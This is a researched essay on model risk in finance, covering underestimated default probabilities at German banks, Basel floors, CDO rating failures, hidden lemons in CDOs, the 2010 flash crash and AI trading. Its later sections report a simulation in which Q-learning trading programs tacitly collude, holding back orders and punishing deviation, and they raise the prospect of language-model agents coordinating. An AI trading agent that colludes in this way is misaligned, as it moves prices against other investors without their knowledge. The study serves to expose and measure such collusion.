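The estimates under internal models were too low in all five years, in the recovery as well as the recession. They were furthest off for the quarter of loans that looked safest, where a low estimate reduces required capital most. Banks put the probability of default on these loans at 0.06 percent on average, but 0.53 percent defaulted. Banks short of capital also reported lower estimates for the same company than banks with plenty. If the banks had used actual default rates, their required capital against the unsecured part of all the loans studied would have been €34.7 billion higher, an increase of 76 percent. That figure may overstate the long-run shortfall, since the five years include a severe recession.

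The banks seem to have known about the risk, since they charged higher interest on the loans that their models rated as safer, even when the borrower was the same company. This evidence is more limited than the rest. The register does not record interest rates, so Behn and colleagues had to work them out from repayments and company accounts, which they could do for fewer than 12,000 of about 297,000 observations.

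When a portfolio switched to the new rules, the estimated probabilities of default (PDs) of its existing borrowers hardly changed. Banks therefore do not seem to have simply lowered their existing estimates, which a supervisor would probably have noticed. The errors were larger in newer loans. PDs fell short of actual defaults by 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and 1 point more in 2010, for loans from the year after the reform than for loans from the year before it. Part of a rating depends on judgement, for example about the quality of a company's managers, and a bank can leave out bad news of this kind without changing the approved model.

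Competition among banks with honest but imperfect models may also have contributed to the low risk estimates, and Behn and colleagues do not rule this out. If five banks compete for the same customer, the one whose model most underestimates the customer's risk will tend to offer the best terms and win the business, so each bank ends up with borrowers whose risk it has underestimated. But a bank that believed its low estimates would have charged these borrowers too little, and these banks charged more.

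After the reform, banks with internal models increased their lending by about 9 percent relative to other banks, particularly to companies with low estimated probabilities of default. Some borrowers will have benefited, and the study does not weigh that benefit against the added danger. But rules designed to match capital to risk helped the largest banks grow while holding less capital than regulators intended.

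Supervisors had approved all of these models and could inspect any of them, but many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters. Supervisors checked the models one at a time, so they had few defaults to judge each one by, and they did not see the interest rates. Loan officers could override a model's estimate, but if they did so too often, the supervisor might tell the bank to revise the model.

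It is hard to say who was accountable for the result. Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud, and a bank could point out that its supervisor had approved the model. The researchers also doubt that supervisors would do much better by writing the models themselves, because banks would adapt to those too, as Goodhart's law predicts.

### Different risk weights for the same borrowers

Comparing banks' estimates with defaults takes years. A quicker check is to compare several banks' estimates for the same borrowers. Britain's Financial Services Authority did this in 2009, when it asked banks to calculate the capital they would hold against the same hypothetical portfolio.

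The Basel Committee later did the same internationally. Its *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) combined data from more than 100 major banks with an exercise in which 32 of them rated the same governments, banks and companies. Average risk weights varied considerably. Much of the variation reflected real differences in what the banks owned, but the banks also disagreed about borrowers they had in common. For some banks, these disagreements were enough to move the reported capital ratio by as much as 2 percentage points above or below a benchmark of 10 percent. An investor therefore could not be sure that a bank reporting 12 percent was safer than one reporting 10 percent. The Committee's *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk*, from earlier that year, includes a similar exercise in which 15 banks assessed a hypothetical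 trading portfolio.

Honest estimates of PD can differ widely for safe borrowers because they so rarely default, so disagreement does not prove that anyone was gaming the rules. Suppose a bank follows 500 borrowers whose true PD is 0.1 percent for ten years. It should expect five defaults. Even if defaults are independent, there is a one in four chance that it will see either two or fewer, or eight or more. With two defaults, it would estimate a PD of 0.04 percent and need capital of about 0.8 percent of its loans. With eight, it would estimate 0.16 percent and need about 2.1 percent. A supervisor looking at one bank's low estimate therefore cannot easily tell whether it results from luck or manipulation.

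European authorities responded with stricter rules for building models and a large round of inspections. The European Banking Authority's (EBA) *Report on the 2025 Credit Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) finds that between 2015 and 2024 banks' estimates of the probability of default (PD) moved closer together for some types of loan, while their estimates of loss given default (LGD) showed no clear trend. The EBA also warns that defaults on most types of household and other retail loans have risen since 2022, in some cases faster than banks' reported PDs.

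Newer data are more favourable to the models than the German study's. *Systematic Backtesting of Probability of Default Models with Regulatory Data* (Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues, 2026) uses reports that EU banks filed from 2017 to 2024 on loans to small and medium-sized companies. On average the reported PDs were about 1.5 times the actual default rates, so most banks' estimates were cautious. A simple statistical test that treats every default as an independent event flagged 16.7 percent of the loans, by value, as having PDs that were too low. The share fell to about 3 percent after allowing for the way defaults cluster in bad years. Correcting the flagged PDs would lower the banks' combined capital ratio by at most 0.1 percentage points.

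These results suggest that closer supervision has helped, but they do not cover LGD estimates or loans to large companies. A PD should also be an average over good and bad years, so it should exceed the default rate in good years. Government support also kept many small firms from failing during the pandemic. Some banks were weaker than the average suggests, and the bottom tenth reported PDs of about half the default rate or less.

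A much cruder safeguard, the EU's 10 percent minimum for a bank's average LGD on home loans, also had a clear effect. When the EBA compared the LGDs banks used under this rule with those in their accounts, where no such minimum applies, many banks' accounting estimates were below 10 percent. The EU's new rules reduce the minimum to 5 percent.

### The dog and the frisbee

In August 2012 Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's director for financial stability, told the Jackson Hole conference that regulators should rely much less on such models. In *The dog and the frisbee*, Haldane and Madouros (2012) write that a physicist would need Newton's laws to calculate where a frisbee will land, but a dog can catch one by running at a speed that keeps its angle of gaze roughly constant. They argue that regulators trying to catch a financial crisis should look for similarly simple rules.

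The argument rests on overfitting, in which a model with many parameters and little data fits accidents of the past as if they were lasting patterns. Haldane and Madouros estimate that a large bank's models could contain several million parameters in total, while a typical credit model draws on 20 to 30 years of data, barely enough to include one crisis. In one simulation, they generated artificial share prices from a known equation and used models of varying complexity to forecast how much the prices would swing. With less than about two years of data, a simple model beat even the equation that had generated the prices. That equation needed some 400 years of data to come out ahead.

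They then tested simple and complex measures on about 100 real banks that each had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. The simple measure was the leverage ratio, a bank's capital divided by its total assets, with no risk weights. During the crisis, 37 of the banks failed or needed government intervention. Their risk-weighted capital ratios had not differed significantly from those of the survivors, but their leverage ratios had been 1.2 percentage points lower on average, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

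The result was the opposite among smaller banks. Haldane and Madouros looked at about 8,500 insured American banks, of which 442 failed after 2007. The risk-weighted ratio predicted failure, but the leverage ratio did not do so reliably. They suggest two explanations. One is that small banks have simpler risks, which are easier to weight correctly. The other is that American banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio, and may have met it by buying riskier assets.

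That second explanation is also the main objection to relying on the leverage ratio. Under a 4 percent leverage requirement, a bank needs $4 of capital for every $100 of assets, whether they are government bonds or loans to struggling companies. The loans pay more, so the bank has a reason to choose them. Before the crisis, no international rule limited leverage, so many of the large banks in the first test had little reason to adjust their balance sheets to the measure. The ratio's success in that test is therefore weak evidence of how well it would work as a binding rule.

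Haldane and Madouros acknowledge the danger and recommend giving the two ratios equal standing. The risk-weighted requirement then limits banks that hold many risky loans, while the leverage requirement limits banks whose models produce implausibly low estimates of risk. They thought the 3 percent leverage minimum in Basel III, the agreement that followed the crisis, was too low. They estimated that the largest banks would have needed more than 7 percent to guard against failure in 2008. In a later review of the research, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) similarly favour simpler rules such as leverage ratios, combined with strong capital requirements.

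### The output floor

In December 2017 the Basel Committee chose to keep internal models but limit how far they can lower a bank's capital requirement. Under its output floor, a bank's total risk-weighted assets must be at least 72.5 percent of the amount given by the standard approach. Basel II had already included temporary floors, which fell from 95 to 80 percent of the Basel I requirement over the first few years.

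If a bank has €100 billion of loans to companies with no external credit rating, the standard approach requires €8 billion of capital, so the floor is €5.8 billion. If the bank's model puts the average PD at 1 percent, the earlier formula gives €5.86 billion, just above the floor. Halving the PD would lower the formula's result to €4.17 billion, but the floor keeps the requirement at €5.8 billion, so required capital falls by €60 million instead of about €1.7 billion.

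In practice, the floor works less well because it applies to the bank as a whole. If a bank's models give high requirements for its other loans, its total may stay above the floor, in which case a low estimate for these companies still reduces the capital it must hold. If a bank is already at the floor, replacing a loan to a shaky company with a loan to a sound one usually doesn't change its requirement, which brings back the weakness of Basel I.

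The United States already had a stricter limit. The Collins amendment, part of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, sets a 100 percent floor, so American banks cannot use internal models to reduce their capital below the standard requirement. In July 2023 American regulators proposed to stop using internal models for credit risk. The banks fought the proposal, and it never took effect in that form. British regulators have scheduled the output floor to start on January 1, 2027, and to reach 72.5 percent in 2030.

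The EU introduced the floor at 50 percent in 2025 and is raising it each year. It is 55 percent in 2026 and will reach 72.5 percent in 2030. According to the EBA, internal models now cover a little under half of EU banks' performing loans and other exposures, but almost 58 percent at the largest banks. At 55 percent, the floor for the bank in the example is €4.4 billion, so halving the PD would still save the bank almost €1.5 billion.

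An exemption in EU law could weaken even the full floor. Until the end of 2032, banks calculating the floor may use a risk weight of 65 percent instead of 100 for companies without an external rating, if their own estimate of the PD is no higher than 0.5 percent. If the bank in the example lowers its estimates from 1 to 0.5 percent, the standard requirement drops from €8 billion to €5.2 billion, and 72.5 percent of that is about €3.8 billion. This is less than the €4.17 billion its model gives, so the floor no longer has an effect.

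## Mortgage securities too complex to value, and instruments only AI could analyse

Before 2008, investors around the world bought securities made from American mortgages because credit rating agencies had graded them AAA, the top grade. These agencies are private firms that grade bonds by their risk of default. Like banks' capital requirements, the grades came from statistical models. Many of the securities that failed worst were collateralised debt obligations (CDOs).

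### One hundred loans in two slices

A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) pools loans or bonds and sells investors slices of the payments. The junior slice absorbs losses first, and the senior slice loses money only after the junior slice is wiped out.

In a simple example, a pool holds 100 loans of $1 million, each with a 5 percent chance of defaulting and losing everything. The junior slice absorbs the first 15 defaults, and the senior slice, worth $85 million, starts to lose money at the sixteenth. If defaults are independent, the senior slice loses money about one time in 27,000, so most of a pool of risky loans has become a very safe security.

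Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a slump in which 30 percent of the borrowers default, and about 2.2 percent default otherwise. The average default rate is still 5 percent. But a slump almost always pushes defaults past 15, so the senior slice loses money about one time in ten. Its average loss in a slump is $15 million, or 18 percent of the slice.

An analyst who examined each loan separately would find the same 5 percent risk in both cases. Past data may not show the difference either. If the chance of a slump is one in ten each year, there is a 35 percent chance of ten years without one. An analyst with data from only those ten years would see a default rate of 2.2 percent and no sign that borrowers default together, and would estimate the senior slice's risk at less than one in 100 million.

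### What the rating agencies assumed

The rating agencies' models allowed for borrowers defaulting together. They drew a random number for each loan from a bell curve, made the numbers tend to be high or low together, and counted a loan as defaulted if its number fell below a cutoff. The Basel formula for bank capital uses the same idea, with R as the strength of the link between borrowers. The agencies had to estimate that link, and they had little historical data for subprime mortgages, which went to borrowers with poor credit records.

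Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2008), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, simulated how much such errors matter. They modelled 40 CDOs, each made from 100 bonds, each with a 5 percent chance of default over five years. The senior slice of each CDO earned an AAA rating, and raising the bonds' chance of default to 10 percent reduced its expected payout by only 0.01 percent.

They then pooled the middle slices of the 40 CDOs and cut that pool into new slices, creating a "CDO-squared". Its middle slice also earned a AAA rating. But if the bonds' true chance of default was 7.5 percent instead of 5, the rating dropped to BBB-, the lowest investment grade. At 10 percent, the slice lost half its expected payout.

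Many mortgage CDOs were in effect CDO-squareds, because they held slices of mortgage pools instead of mortgages. *Collateral Damage* (Cordell, Huang and Williams, 2012) shows that losses of about 8 percent on subprime mortgages were enough to wipe out the BBB-rated bonds that filled many CDOs. Forecasters in early 2007 already expected losses of 3 to 5 percent. Rating agencies assumed that these bonds would mostly fail separately. They treated a CDO as more diversified if it held bonds from different dealers, but those bonds were nearly identical, because each dealer's bonds already contained mortgages from all over the country, made in the same few years.

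Dealers also used the same bonds repeatedly. About 5,500 BBB-rated subprime bonds appeared some 37,000 times in the 727 CDOs that Cordell and colleagues identified, often through contracts that copied a bond's gains and losses without anyone having to own it. This turned $64 billion of bonds into $140 billion of CDO assets.

Those CDOs raised $641 billion between 1999 and 2007. Cordell and colleagues estimated in 2012 that investors would lose $420 billion of it. The safest AAA slices lost 55 percent on average and the junior AAA slices 80 percent. These figures exclude CDOs made from corporate loans, so they measure the failure of mortgage CDOs, not of slicing in general.

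### Who was relying on whom

Investors had relied on the rating agencies to judge risk, and many funds could buy only highly rated bonds. Issuers paid for the ratings, and by 2006 rating structured products such as mortgage securities brought in 44 percent of revenue at Moody's, one of the three big agencies.

Benmelech and Dlugosz, in *Credit Rating Crisis 2009*, put much of the blame for the failed ratings on models that ignored how a weak economy makes borrowers default together. They accept that some issuers probably shopped around for the most lenient agency, but point out that more than 80 percent of slices had ratings from two or three agencies. A second rating helped little when it came from a similar model. Cordell and colleagues found no significant difference in losses between AAA slices rated by all three big agencies and those rated only by Moody's and Standard & Poor's. The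 agencies had also published their methods, so dealers could work out in advance how much protection a slice needed to reach AAA and supply no more, as Goodhart's law would predict.

The dealers do not seem to have understood the risk much better. If they had knowingly sold bad CDOs, the worst should have come from banks betting against mortgages, such as Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank. After allowing for what the CDOs contained, Cordell and colleagues found the heaviest losses on those from Morgan Stanley, Citigroup, Bear Stearns and UBS, which had themselves all lost billions on CDOs.

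Standard & Poor's paid $1.375 billion in 2015 and Moody's paid $864 million in 2017 to settle government claims over their ratings of mortgage securities.

### How a seller could hide bad loans in full view

Better models would have prevented much of this. But *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) argues that a seller who knows which loans are bad might still cheat buyers, even if the buyers' model of the loans is exactly right and every buyer can see what every CDO contains.

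Economists call the bad loans "lemons", after a 1970 paper by George Akerlof on used cars. If a sound car is worth $1,000 and one car in five is a worthless lemon, a buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most $800. Owners of sound cars then refuse to sell, and the market can collapse. CDOs should ease this problem, because a few lemons barely affect a senior slice.

That protection depends on how the seller distributes the lemons. Suppose a bank sells 1,000 CDOs with 100 loans each. To keep the arithmetic simple, Arora and colleagues let half of all sound loans default, so a CDO expects 50 defaults, give or take about 5. Each CDO pays in full unless more than 65 loans default, and then pays nothing. Now let 2,000 of the 100,000 loans be lemons that are certain to default:

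| What the seller does | CDOs that fail, on average |
|---|---|
| No lemons | 0.9 of 1,000 |
| Two lemons in every CDO | 1.6 of 1,000 |
| Thirty lemons in each of 66 CDOs | 31 of 1,000 |

Thirty lemons raise a CDO's expected defaults from 50 to 65, right at the limit, so it fails almost half the time. With the same loans, the seller can make about twenty times as many CDOs fail by clustering the lemons.

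All-or-nothing CDOs are the most exposed to rigging, and their buyers' losses can exceed the value of all the lemons. The more common kind, which passes on only the losses beyond its threshold, is less exposed. If the bank holds 100 loans of each type, senior buyers bear roughly 1 percent of the cost of the lemons in an honest arrangement and roughly 10 percent in a rigged one, ignoring constant factors. Even the rigged version is then safer than buying the loans directly, which weakens the paper's claim that derivatives can make the lemons problem worse.

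Honest sellers can also lose money, because they cannot prove that they have not set a trap. In a numerical example with all-or-nothing CDOs, a seller who offers the loans directly loses 6.2 percent of what the loans would be worth without lemons, because buyers fear getting lemons. Selling CDOs instead cuts the loss to 2.3 percent if buyers can check for traps, but raises it to 8.5 percent if they cannot.

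### Why the trap may be hard to find

Buyers know which types of loan each CDO contains, such as loans to people with a certain credit score in a certain county, but not which types are lemons. A graph of the CDOs' contents has a dot for each type and each CDO, and a line wherever a CDO contains a loan of that type. A trap is a group of types and a group of CDOs with unusually many lines between them, which computer scientists call a dense subgraph.

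A buyer with unlimited computing power could check every possible group. If there are 5,000 types and 100 of them are lemons, the number of groups to check has more than 200 digits. Faster methods exist for easy cases. In the example above, two rigged CDOs would share about ten types of loan, while two unrigged ones would share about two, and a simple program would detect the difference. But in much larger portfolios, a seller can make the rigging too slight to distinguish from chance overlaps and still profit from it.

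The result therefore depends on the assumption that no fast method can tell a random network from one with a faint dense subgraph planted in it. This is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. When the paper first circulated, one objection was that computers often solve problems that are hard in theory, because the theory concerns the worst case. *Dense-Subset Break-the-Bank Challenge*, a post on the blog Healthy Algorithms, notes in reply that under this assumption, typical cases are hard too.

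Nobody has proved it, but one reason to believe it is that a large family of tests fails. These "low-degree" tests combine only a few lines of the network at a time, as when a program counts the types that two CDOs share. According to *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025), they stop finding planted dense subgraphs at the same point as the best known algorithms. *Rigorous Low-Degree Implications for Planted Subgraph Detection* (2026) lists many other problems in which low-degree tests have correctly predicted where fast methods stop working.

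This argument weakened in July 2026. *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) constructs networks that no low-degree test can distinguish at all from random ones, but that a quick algebraic calculation can, even after someone has changed a small share of the lines. The calculation exploits hidden algebraic structure built into these networks, which a planted cluster of bad loans need not have. As far as anyone knows, the trap is still hard to find, but the failure of low-degree tests is no longer a general reason to think that a problem is hard.

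Arora and colleagues do not show that any bank tampered with its products in this way. In some versions of their model, buyers could not prove tampering even after seeing which loans had defaulted, so historical data may never show whether it happened. The known cases of cheating were simpler. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, a shorter account of the research for a computing magazine, describes the Abacus CDO of 2007. The Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that Goldman Sachs had let a hedge fund that was betting against the CDO help choose its mortgages. Two European banks that didn't know about the fund's role lost almost $1 billion, and more computing power would not have revealed it to them. Goldman paid $550 million to settle the case.

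### What stronger AI would change

AI should help most with the kind of failure that occurred with these CDOs. Cordell and colleagues stress that everything about them was "public and, therefore, knowable at any time". Using a commercial database and much expert labour, they traced bonds through layers of CDOs back to the mortgages. Software that can read contracts and follow thousands of links makes this work much cheaper, and a buyer who had done it in 2006 would have found the same bonds recurring across CDOs.

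A buyer who read every document would still not have learned how likely a nationwide fall in house prices was. In the example with 100 loans, no method can estimate the size of a slump from ten years of data that don't include one. AI could still make the analyst test the effect of a slump, but a supervisor can also require that test, and a spreadsheet is enough to run it.

When a seller can hide traps in a portfolio, the advantage depends on who moves last. The seller can run the buyers' software on each draft and keep a trap that the software misses. Buyers can respond by keeping their methods private and by storing the records. Software ten years later may easily find a trap that this year's software can't, and a seller who expects that has a reason to stay honest.

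If the assumption about dense subgraphs is true, no AI on an ordinary computer can reliably find faint traps in very large portfolios. If it is false, AI may discover a faster method, since AI systems have become good at finding new algorithms. Arora and colleagues note that a better algorithm would shrink the trap a seller can hide, so even partial progress would help buyers.

### Harari's warning

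The historian Yuval Noah Harari worried in November 2023 that AI might create financial systems that only AI could understand, according to CARE's *Yuval Noah Harari says AI has potential to cause 'catastrophic' financial crisis*. The article compares such systems with CDOs, which regulators supervised poorly because few people understood them. In December 2024 Harari told Bruce Edwards of the International Monetary Fund's magazine that AI systems might invent financial products that nobody would be "capable of understanding, let alone regulating".

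Harari gave no example of such an instrument in either account, and in 2024 he was making a forecast. But software has long helped people design securities. In 2007 Flener, Pearson and colleagues published *Design of Financial CDO Squared Transactions Using Constraint Programming*, which used constraint programming, an older branch of AI, to choose the contents of a CDO-squared so that its parts overlapped as little as possible. People set the goal and could check the result by counting the overlaps.

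CDOs are also an imperfect comparison for instruments that no human could analyse, because people could understand CDOs, although most buyers did not pay to do so. Arora and colleagues describe an instrument that no buyer could value, and a person could write it today. It is easy to multiply 7,019 by 5,683 and get 39,888,977, but much harder to find the two factors from the product. If the product had 1,000 digits, no ordinary computer could find them in any reasonable time. A seller could write a contract that contains such a number and pays out only if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole number, is the last digit of one of its factors. Only the seller, who knows the factors, could value the contract fairly well.

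In that case, at least the seller understands the instrument. Even the seller could not explain Harari's device, which might be a bond whose interest payments depend on the output of a large neural network. A court could rerun the network to settle what the issuer owed. But no person could predict which events would raise or lower the payments, so a buyer would have to rely on another program's valuation, much as buyers of CDOs relied on ratings. If most buyers used the same program, a mistake in it would affect them all.

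One might expect investors to refuse such a thing. The evidence on what they already buy is not reassuring.

### Why banks sell complicated products

Célérier and Vallée (2017), in *Catering to Investors Through Security Design*, studied about 55,000 structured products that banks sold to European households between 2002 and 2010. Such a product might pay 8 percent a year if a share index stays above its starting level, and expose the buyer to losses if it does not. The best-case return, here 8 percent, is called the headline rate. Products with higher headline rates tended to be more complex and riskier, and banks appeared to earn more on them. As market interest rates fell over the period, the gap between them and headline rates widened, and the products became more complex.

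Célérier and Vallée conclude that banks design products to attract people who want high returns, and that complexity helps hide the risk. Complexity rose as market rates fell, when customers were most disappointed with ordinary savings. Complex products also cost more to create and manage, which might explain part of their higher margins but would not explain why complexity rose when it did.

Professional investors also misjudged CDOs. Slices rated AAA paid more than AAA corporate bonds, and buyers took this for a bargain. Cordell and colleagues found that AAA slices with higher interest margins later suffered larger losses, so the margins reflected differences in risk that the ratings missed.

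### Disclosure, standard designs, approval and bans

Mortgage CDOs give little reason for optimism about disclosure, because any large investor could already buy most of the information. Disclosure still has some value, since the ten CDOs out of 727 that gave no details of their assets did worse than otherwise similar ones. It will probably work better as AI makes checking cheaper, but it can't expose a trap that nobody has the computing power to find.

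American and European law now requires sellers in many securitisations to keep a share of what they sell, which gives them a reason not to cheat buyers. The requirement does little when the sellers themselves wrongly believe the securities are sound, as the losses at Citigroup and UBS suggest.

Standard designs could limit the damage from the hidden trap. *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* (Zuckerman, 2010) relies on the fact that building a network with no dense subgraph can be much easier than checking whether someone else's network has one. A regulator could publish such a network and require sellers to use it. The seller would still choose which loan goes where, but Zuckerman proves that no choice could do much more damage than a random one. Simpler precautions are weaker. For example, if the seller had to shuffle the loans using a code based on the time of day, it could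 try many times of day and keep the most profitable shuffle.

Zuckerman's design accounts for slumps that hit many loans at once, but it controls only how bad loans are distributed among the CDOs. A seller could still fill the whole portfolio with bad loans, as happened with Abacus. The design also works best when each loan or type of loan appears in fairly few CDOs, but in 2006 the same bonds often appeared in many.

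Some critics of derivatives want regulators to approve each new product before sale, as they do with medicines. American futures exchanges needed such approval for every new contract until 2000. Opponents say that approval would slow useful innovation. It would also be difficult in practice, because a regulator can no more solve a hard computing problem than a buyer can. Approval makes more sense if the seller has to prove that the product is safe, because regulators could then reject an instrument that nobody can explain, without having to understand it first. A seller could provide that proof for a design like Zuckerman's, but not for a bond whose payments depend on a neural network.

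A ban needs even less analysis, provided the law can describe what it bans. Since 2019 the EU has prohibited most securitisations of securitisations, including the CDO-squared. The rule is crude, but it fits Coval and colleagues' finding that small errors became disastrous in the second round of slicing. Belgium's regulator has asked banks since 2011 not to sell households products that use more than three mechanisms to calculate the return. Banks can get around this limit by packing more into each mechanism, and it will exclude some harmless products. But anyone can check whether a product complies by counting the mechanisms in its contract.

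## Trading algorithms whose behaviour regulators could not read

Trading programs place and cancel orders in fractions of a second, so regulators usually have to work out afterwards what happened. The best-known case is the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when American share prices plunged and then recovered most of the loss within about half an hour.

### The flash crash

Bad economic news from Europe had made investors nervous all day, and by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers, according to *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American futures regulator. At 2:32 p.m. a large investor started a program to sell $4.1 billion worth of E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell 75,000 contracts, keeping its sales at about 9 percent of the market's trading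 volume regardless of price or time.

This instruction was riskier than it looked because the program would sell faster whenever trading volume rose. *The Flash Crash*, a set of slides on trading records from that week, gives an average daily volume of about 2.4 million contracts over the three previous days, or roughly 5,900 a minute. At that pace, 9 percent is about 530 contracts a minute, and the sale would have taken more than two hours. But volume was far higher that afternoon, partly because high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell within moments, were passing contracts back and forth among themselves. Those trades counted as volume, so the selling program sped up and finished in about 20 minutes.

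The E-mini fell 5 percent in the four and a half minutes before 2:45:28, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Other traders had been buying the cheap futures and selling the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's software stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price stabilised and then rose.

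Individual shares had a separate crisis. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had withdrawn, and orders reached "stub quotes", placeholder prices that nobody expects to use. Some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reports that the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points before closing 348 points down.

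### Five months for an explanation, five years for a suspect

| Event | Time since the crash |
|---|---|
| Preliminary official findings, May 18, 2010 | 12 days |
| Final official report, September 30, 2010 | 147 days |
| CFTC announces charges against Navinder Sarao, April 21, 2015 | Almost 5 years |
| Sarao pleads guilty, November 9, 2016 | 6½ years |

The CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could demand records from exchanges and traders, but still needed nearly five months to explain a few minutes of trading. The selling program followed an instruction that can be stated in one sentence, but it was hard to work out how thousands of traders and programs had reacted to one another across several markets.

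Many readers were unconvinced by the final report, which stressed the danger of a large automated sale that ignores price. Varma (2010), in *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing*, complained that it had impressive graphs but few convincing explanations. The figures that FOW quotes from the investigation also suggest that this sale was only part of the cause. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, less than half of the 80,000 that investors of its kind had sold, net of purchases. The program sold its remaining contracts while the market was stabilising and recovering.

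The investigators had also missed a suspect. In October 2010, WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* quoted an analyst as saying that "there was no market manipulation". In April 2015 the CFTC (2015) accused Sarao, a trader in west London, of manipulation that contributed to the conditions behind the crash. He had used a program to place large orders that he meant to cancel, a practice called spoofing, which made other traders think that many people wanted to sell. He made almost $900,000 on the day of the crash, according to Arkansas Online. The law firm Hagens Berman says that its client, an outside whistleblower, prompted the case.

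Sarao's guilty plea did not settle what caused the crash. The Justice Department's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao* records his admission that he used such methods from at least January 2009 to April 2014. The E-mini market did not collapse like this on his other trading days, so his orders were at most one cause among several.

### What circuit breakers can do

A circuit breaker automatically halts trading when prices move too far or too fast. The one that stopped E-mini trading activates when the next trades would push the price beyond a set distance. The pause lasted five seconds, which was too short for anyone to diagnose the crash but gave buyers time to place orders. The exchange's engineers only had to choose a threshold and a length for the pause, and did not need to know what would trigger it.

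CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, told the SEC that its markets had functioned properly that day. But its pause covered only its own contracts, and the stock exchanges had no common pause for individual shares. The market-wide circuit breakers introduced after the 1987 crash did not activate because the overall fall was too small. In June 2010 the SEC and the industry's own regulator began a trial of circuit breakers for individual shares.

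Brunnermeier accepts that circuit breakers have helped contain flash crashes, but expects AI traders to exploit them. When a price nears the threshold for a halt, traders may rush to sell before trading stops and so trigger the halt, which economists call the magnet effect. A program could also trigger a halt deliberately to shut out its rivals, or take positions in advance for when trading resumes.

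A circuit breaker also cannot detect programs that trade smoothly every day at prices slightly too favourable to themselves.

### Two programs that learn to hold back

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which this happens. In each period, two trading programs learn what an asset is worth and decide how much to buy or sell. Other investors trade without that knowledge. A market maker, the dealer who sets the price, sees only the combined total of the programs' orders and some random orders.

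Suppose the asset is usually worth $100, but both programs know that it is worth $112 today, and every 1,000 units they buy raise the price by $1. In this simplified version of the model, the possible results are:

| | Units each program buys | Price | Profit of each program |
|---|---|---|---|
| They compete | 4,000 | $108 | $16,000 |
| They act as a cartel | 3,000 | $106 | $18,000 |
| One breaks ranks | 4,500 and 3,000 | $107.50 | $20,250 and $13,500 |

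Both do better if both hold back, but each can earn more in the short run by cheating. Members of human cartels usually manage this temptation by talking to one another and threatening anyone who cheats.

These programs cannot communicate. Each uses Q-learning, the trial-and-error method that researchers have also tried for setting interest rates, and keeps its own table of how well each order size has paid in each situation. A situation consists of the asset's value today, its value last period and last period's price. The table has 3,100 situations and 15 order sizes, and nothing in it refers to a rival. When random orders are few and many investors trade without regard to news, learning goes through these stages:

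1. At first both programs choose their orders at random. Large orders earn the most against a rival that trades at random, so they get the highest values in the table.
2. Random choices become rarer and both programs place large orders. These push the price close to the asset's true value, profits shrink, and the values for large orders fall.
3. After periods in which the price has moved only moderately, small orders eventually have the highest values. Both programs place small orders, the price again moves moderately, and the same situation returns. Profits are good, so the habit strengthens.
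4. After periods in which the price has moved sharply, large orders still have the highest values. If one program suddenly buys more, the price jumps, both place large orders in the next period, and both earn less than usual.

The last stage works as a punishment for deviating, although neither program has any concept of punishment. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy. To test for it, Dou and colleagues forced one trained program to place a larger order for one period. That program earned more at its rival's expense, and in the next period both traded aggressively and earned less. When the researchers removed the last period's price from the programs' memory, the extra profits disappeared.

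### Collusion by mistake

When random orders are large, last period's price reveals little about what the rival did, so the price-trigger strategy stops working. The programs still restrain their trading because of a flaw in how they learn.

A large order loses more than a small one when random orders push the price the wrong way. After a big loss, the program lowers its estimate of that order size's value and stops choosing it, so it gets no later results to correct the estimate if the loss was bad luck. After a big win, it raises the estimate and keeps choosing that size, and later results correct the error. Large orders therefore end up undervalued. Both programs place small orders, and each benefits because the other does too. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", in contrast to the "artificial intelligence" of the price trigger.

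The forced-order test distinguishes the two mechanisms. In the noisy market, the program forced to place a larger order earned more and its rival did not respond, yet the first program immediately returned to small orders.

To measure collusion, the researchers use an index that is 0 when the programs earn the competitive profit and 1 when they earn as much as a cartel:

index = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

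When there was little noise, the index averaged about 0.75 over 1,000 runs, and profits were about 10 percent above the competitive level. In the example, an index of 0.75 means each program buys 3,500 units and earns $17,500. The price stops at $107, $5 below the true value instead of $4. An investor who sells that day loses an extra dollar per unit and has no way of noticing.

Dou and colleagues measure price efficiency by this gap between price and value, and by how much of the programs' information reaches the market through their orders. They also measure liquidity, roughly how easily the market absorbs random orders. All three measures worsen as collusion increases, whichever mechanism causes it. Competition helps, as the index was lower with nine programs than with two.

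A regulator could read every entry in these tables and still not foresee the result. The finance professor Thierry Foucault described a similar experiment with price-setting programs at a May conference, according to the Atlanta Fed's *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026). His team could very easily describe what the programs did but found it very difficult to predict or explain.

### Do language models coordinate too?

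Many newer trading agents use large language models (LLMs) and may behave differently from older ones. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Ex Machina*, compared the two kinds of software in a game about an investment fund. Each investor decides whether to stay or withdraw early, and staying becomes less attractive as more of the others withdraw. When the fund's assets are neither clearly good nor clearly bad, everyone staying and everyone withdrawing are both stable outcomes.

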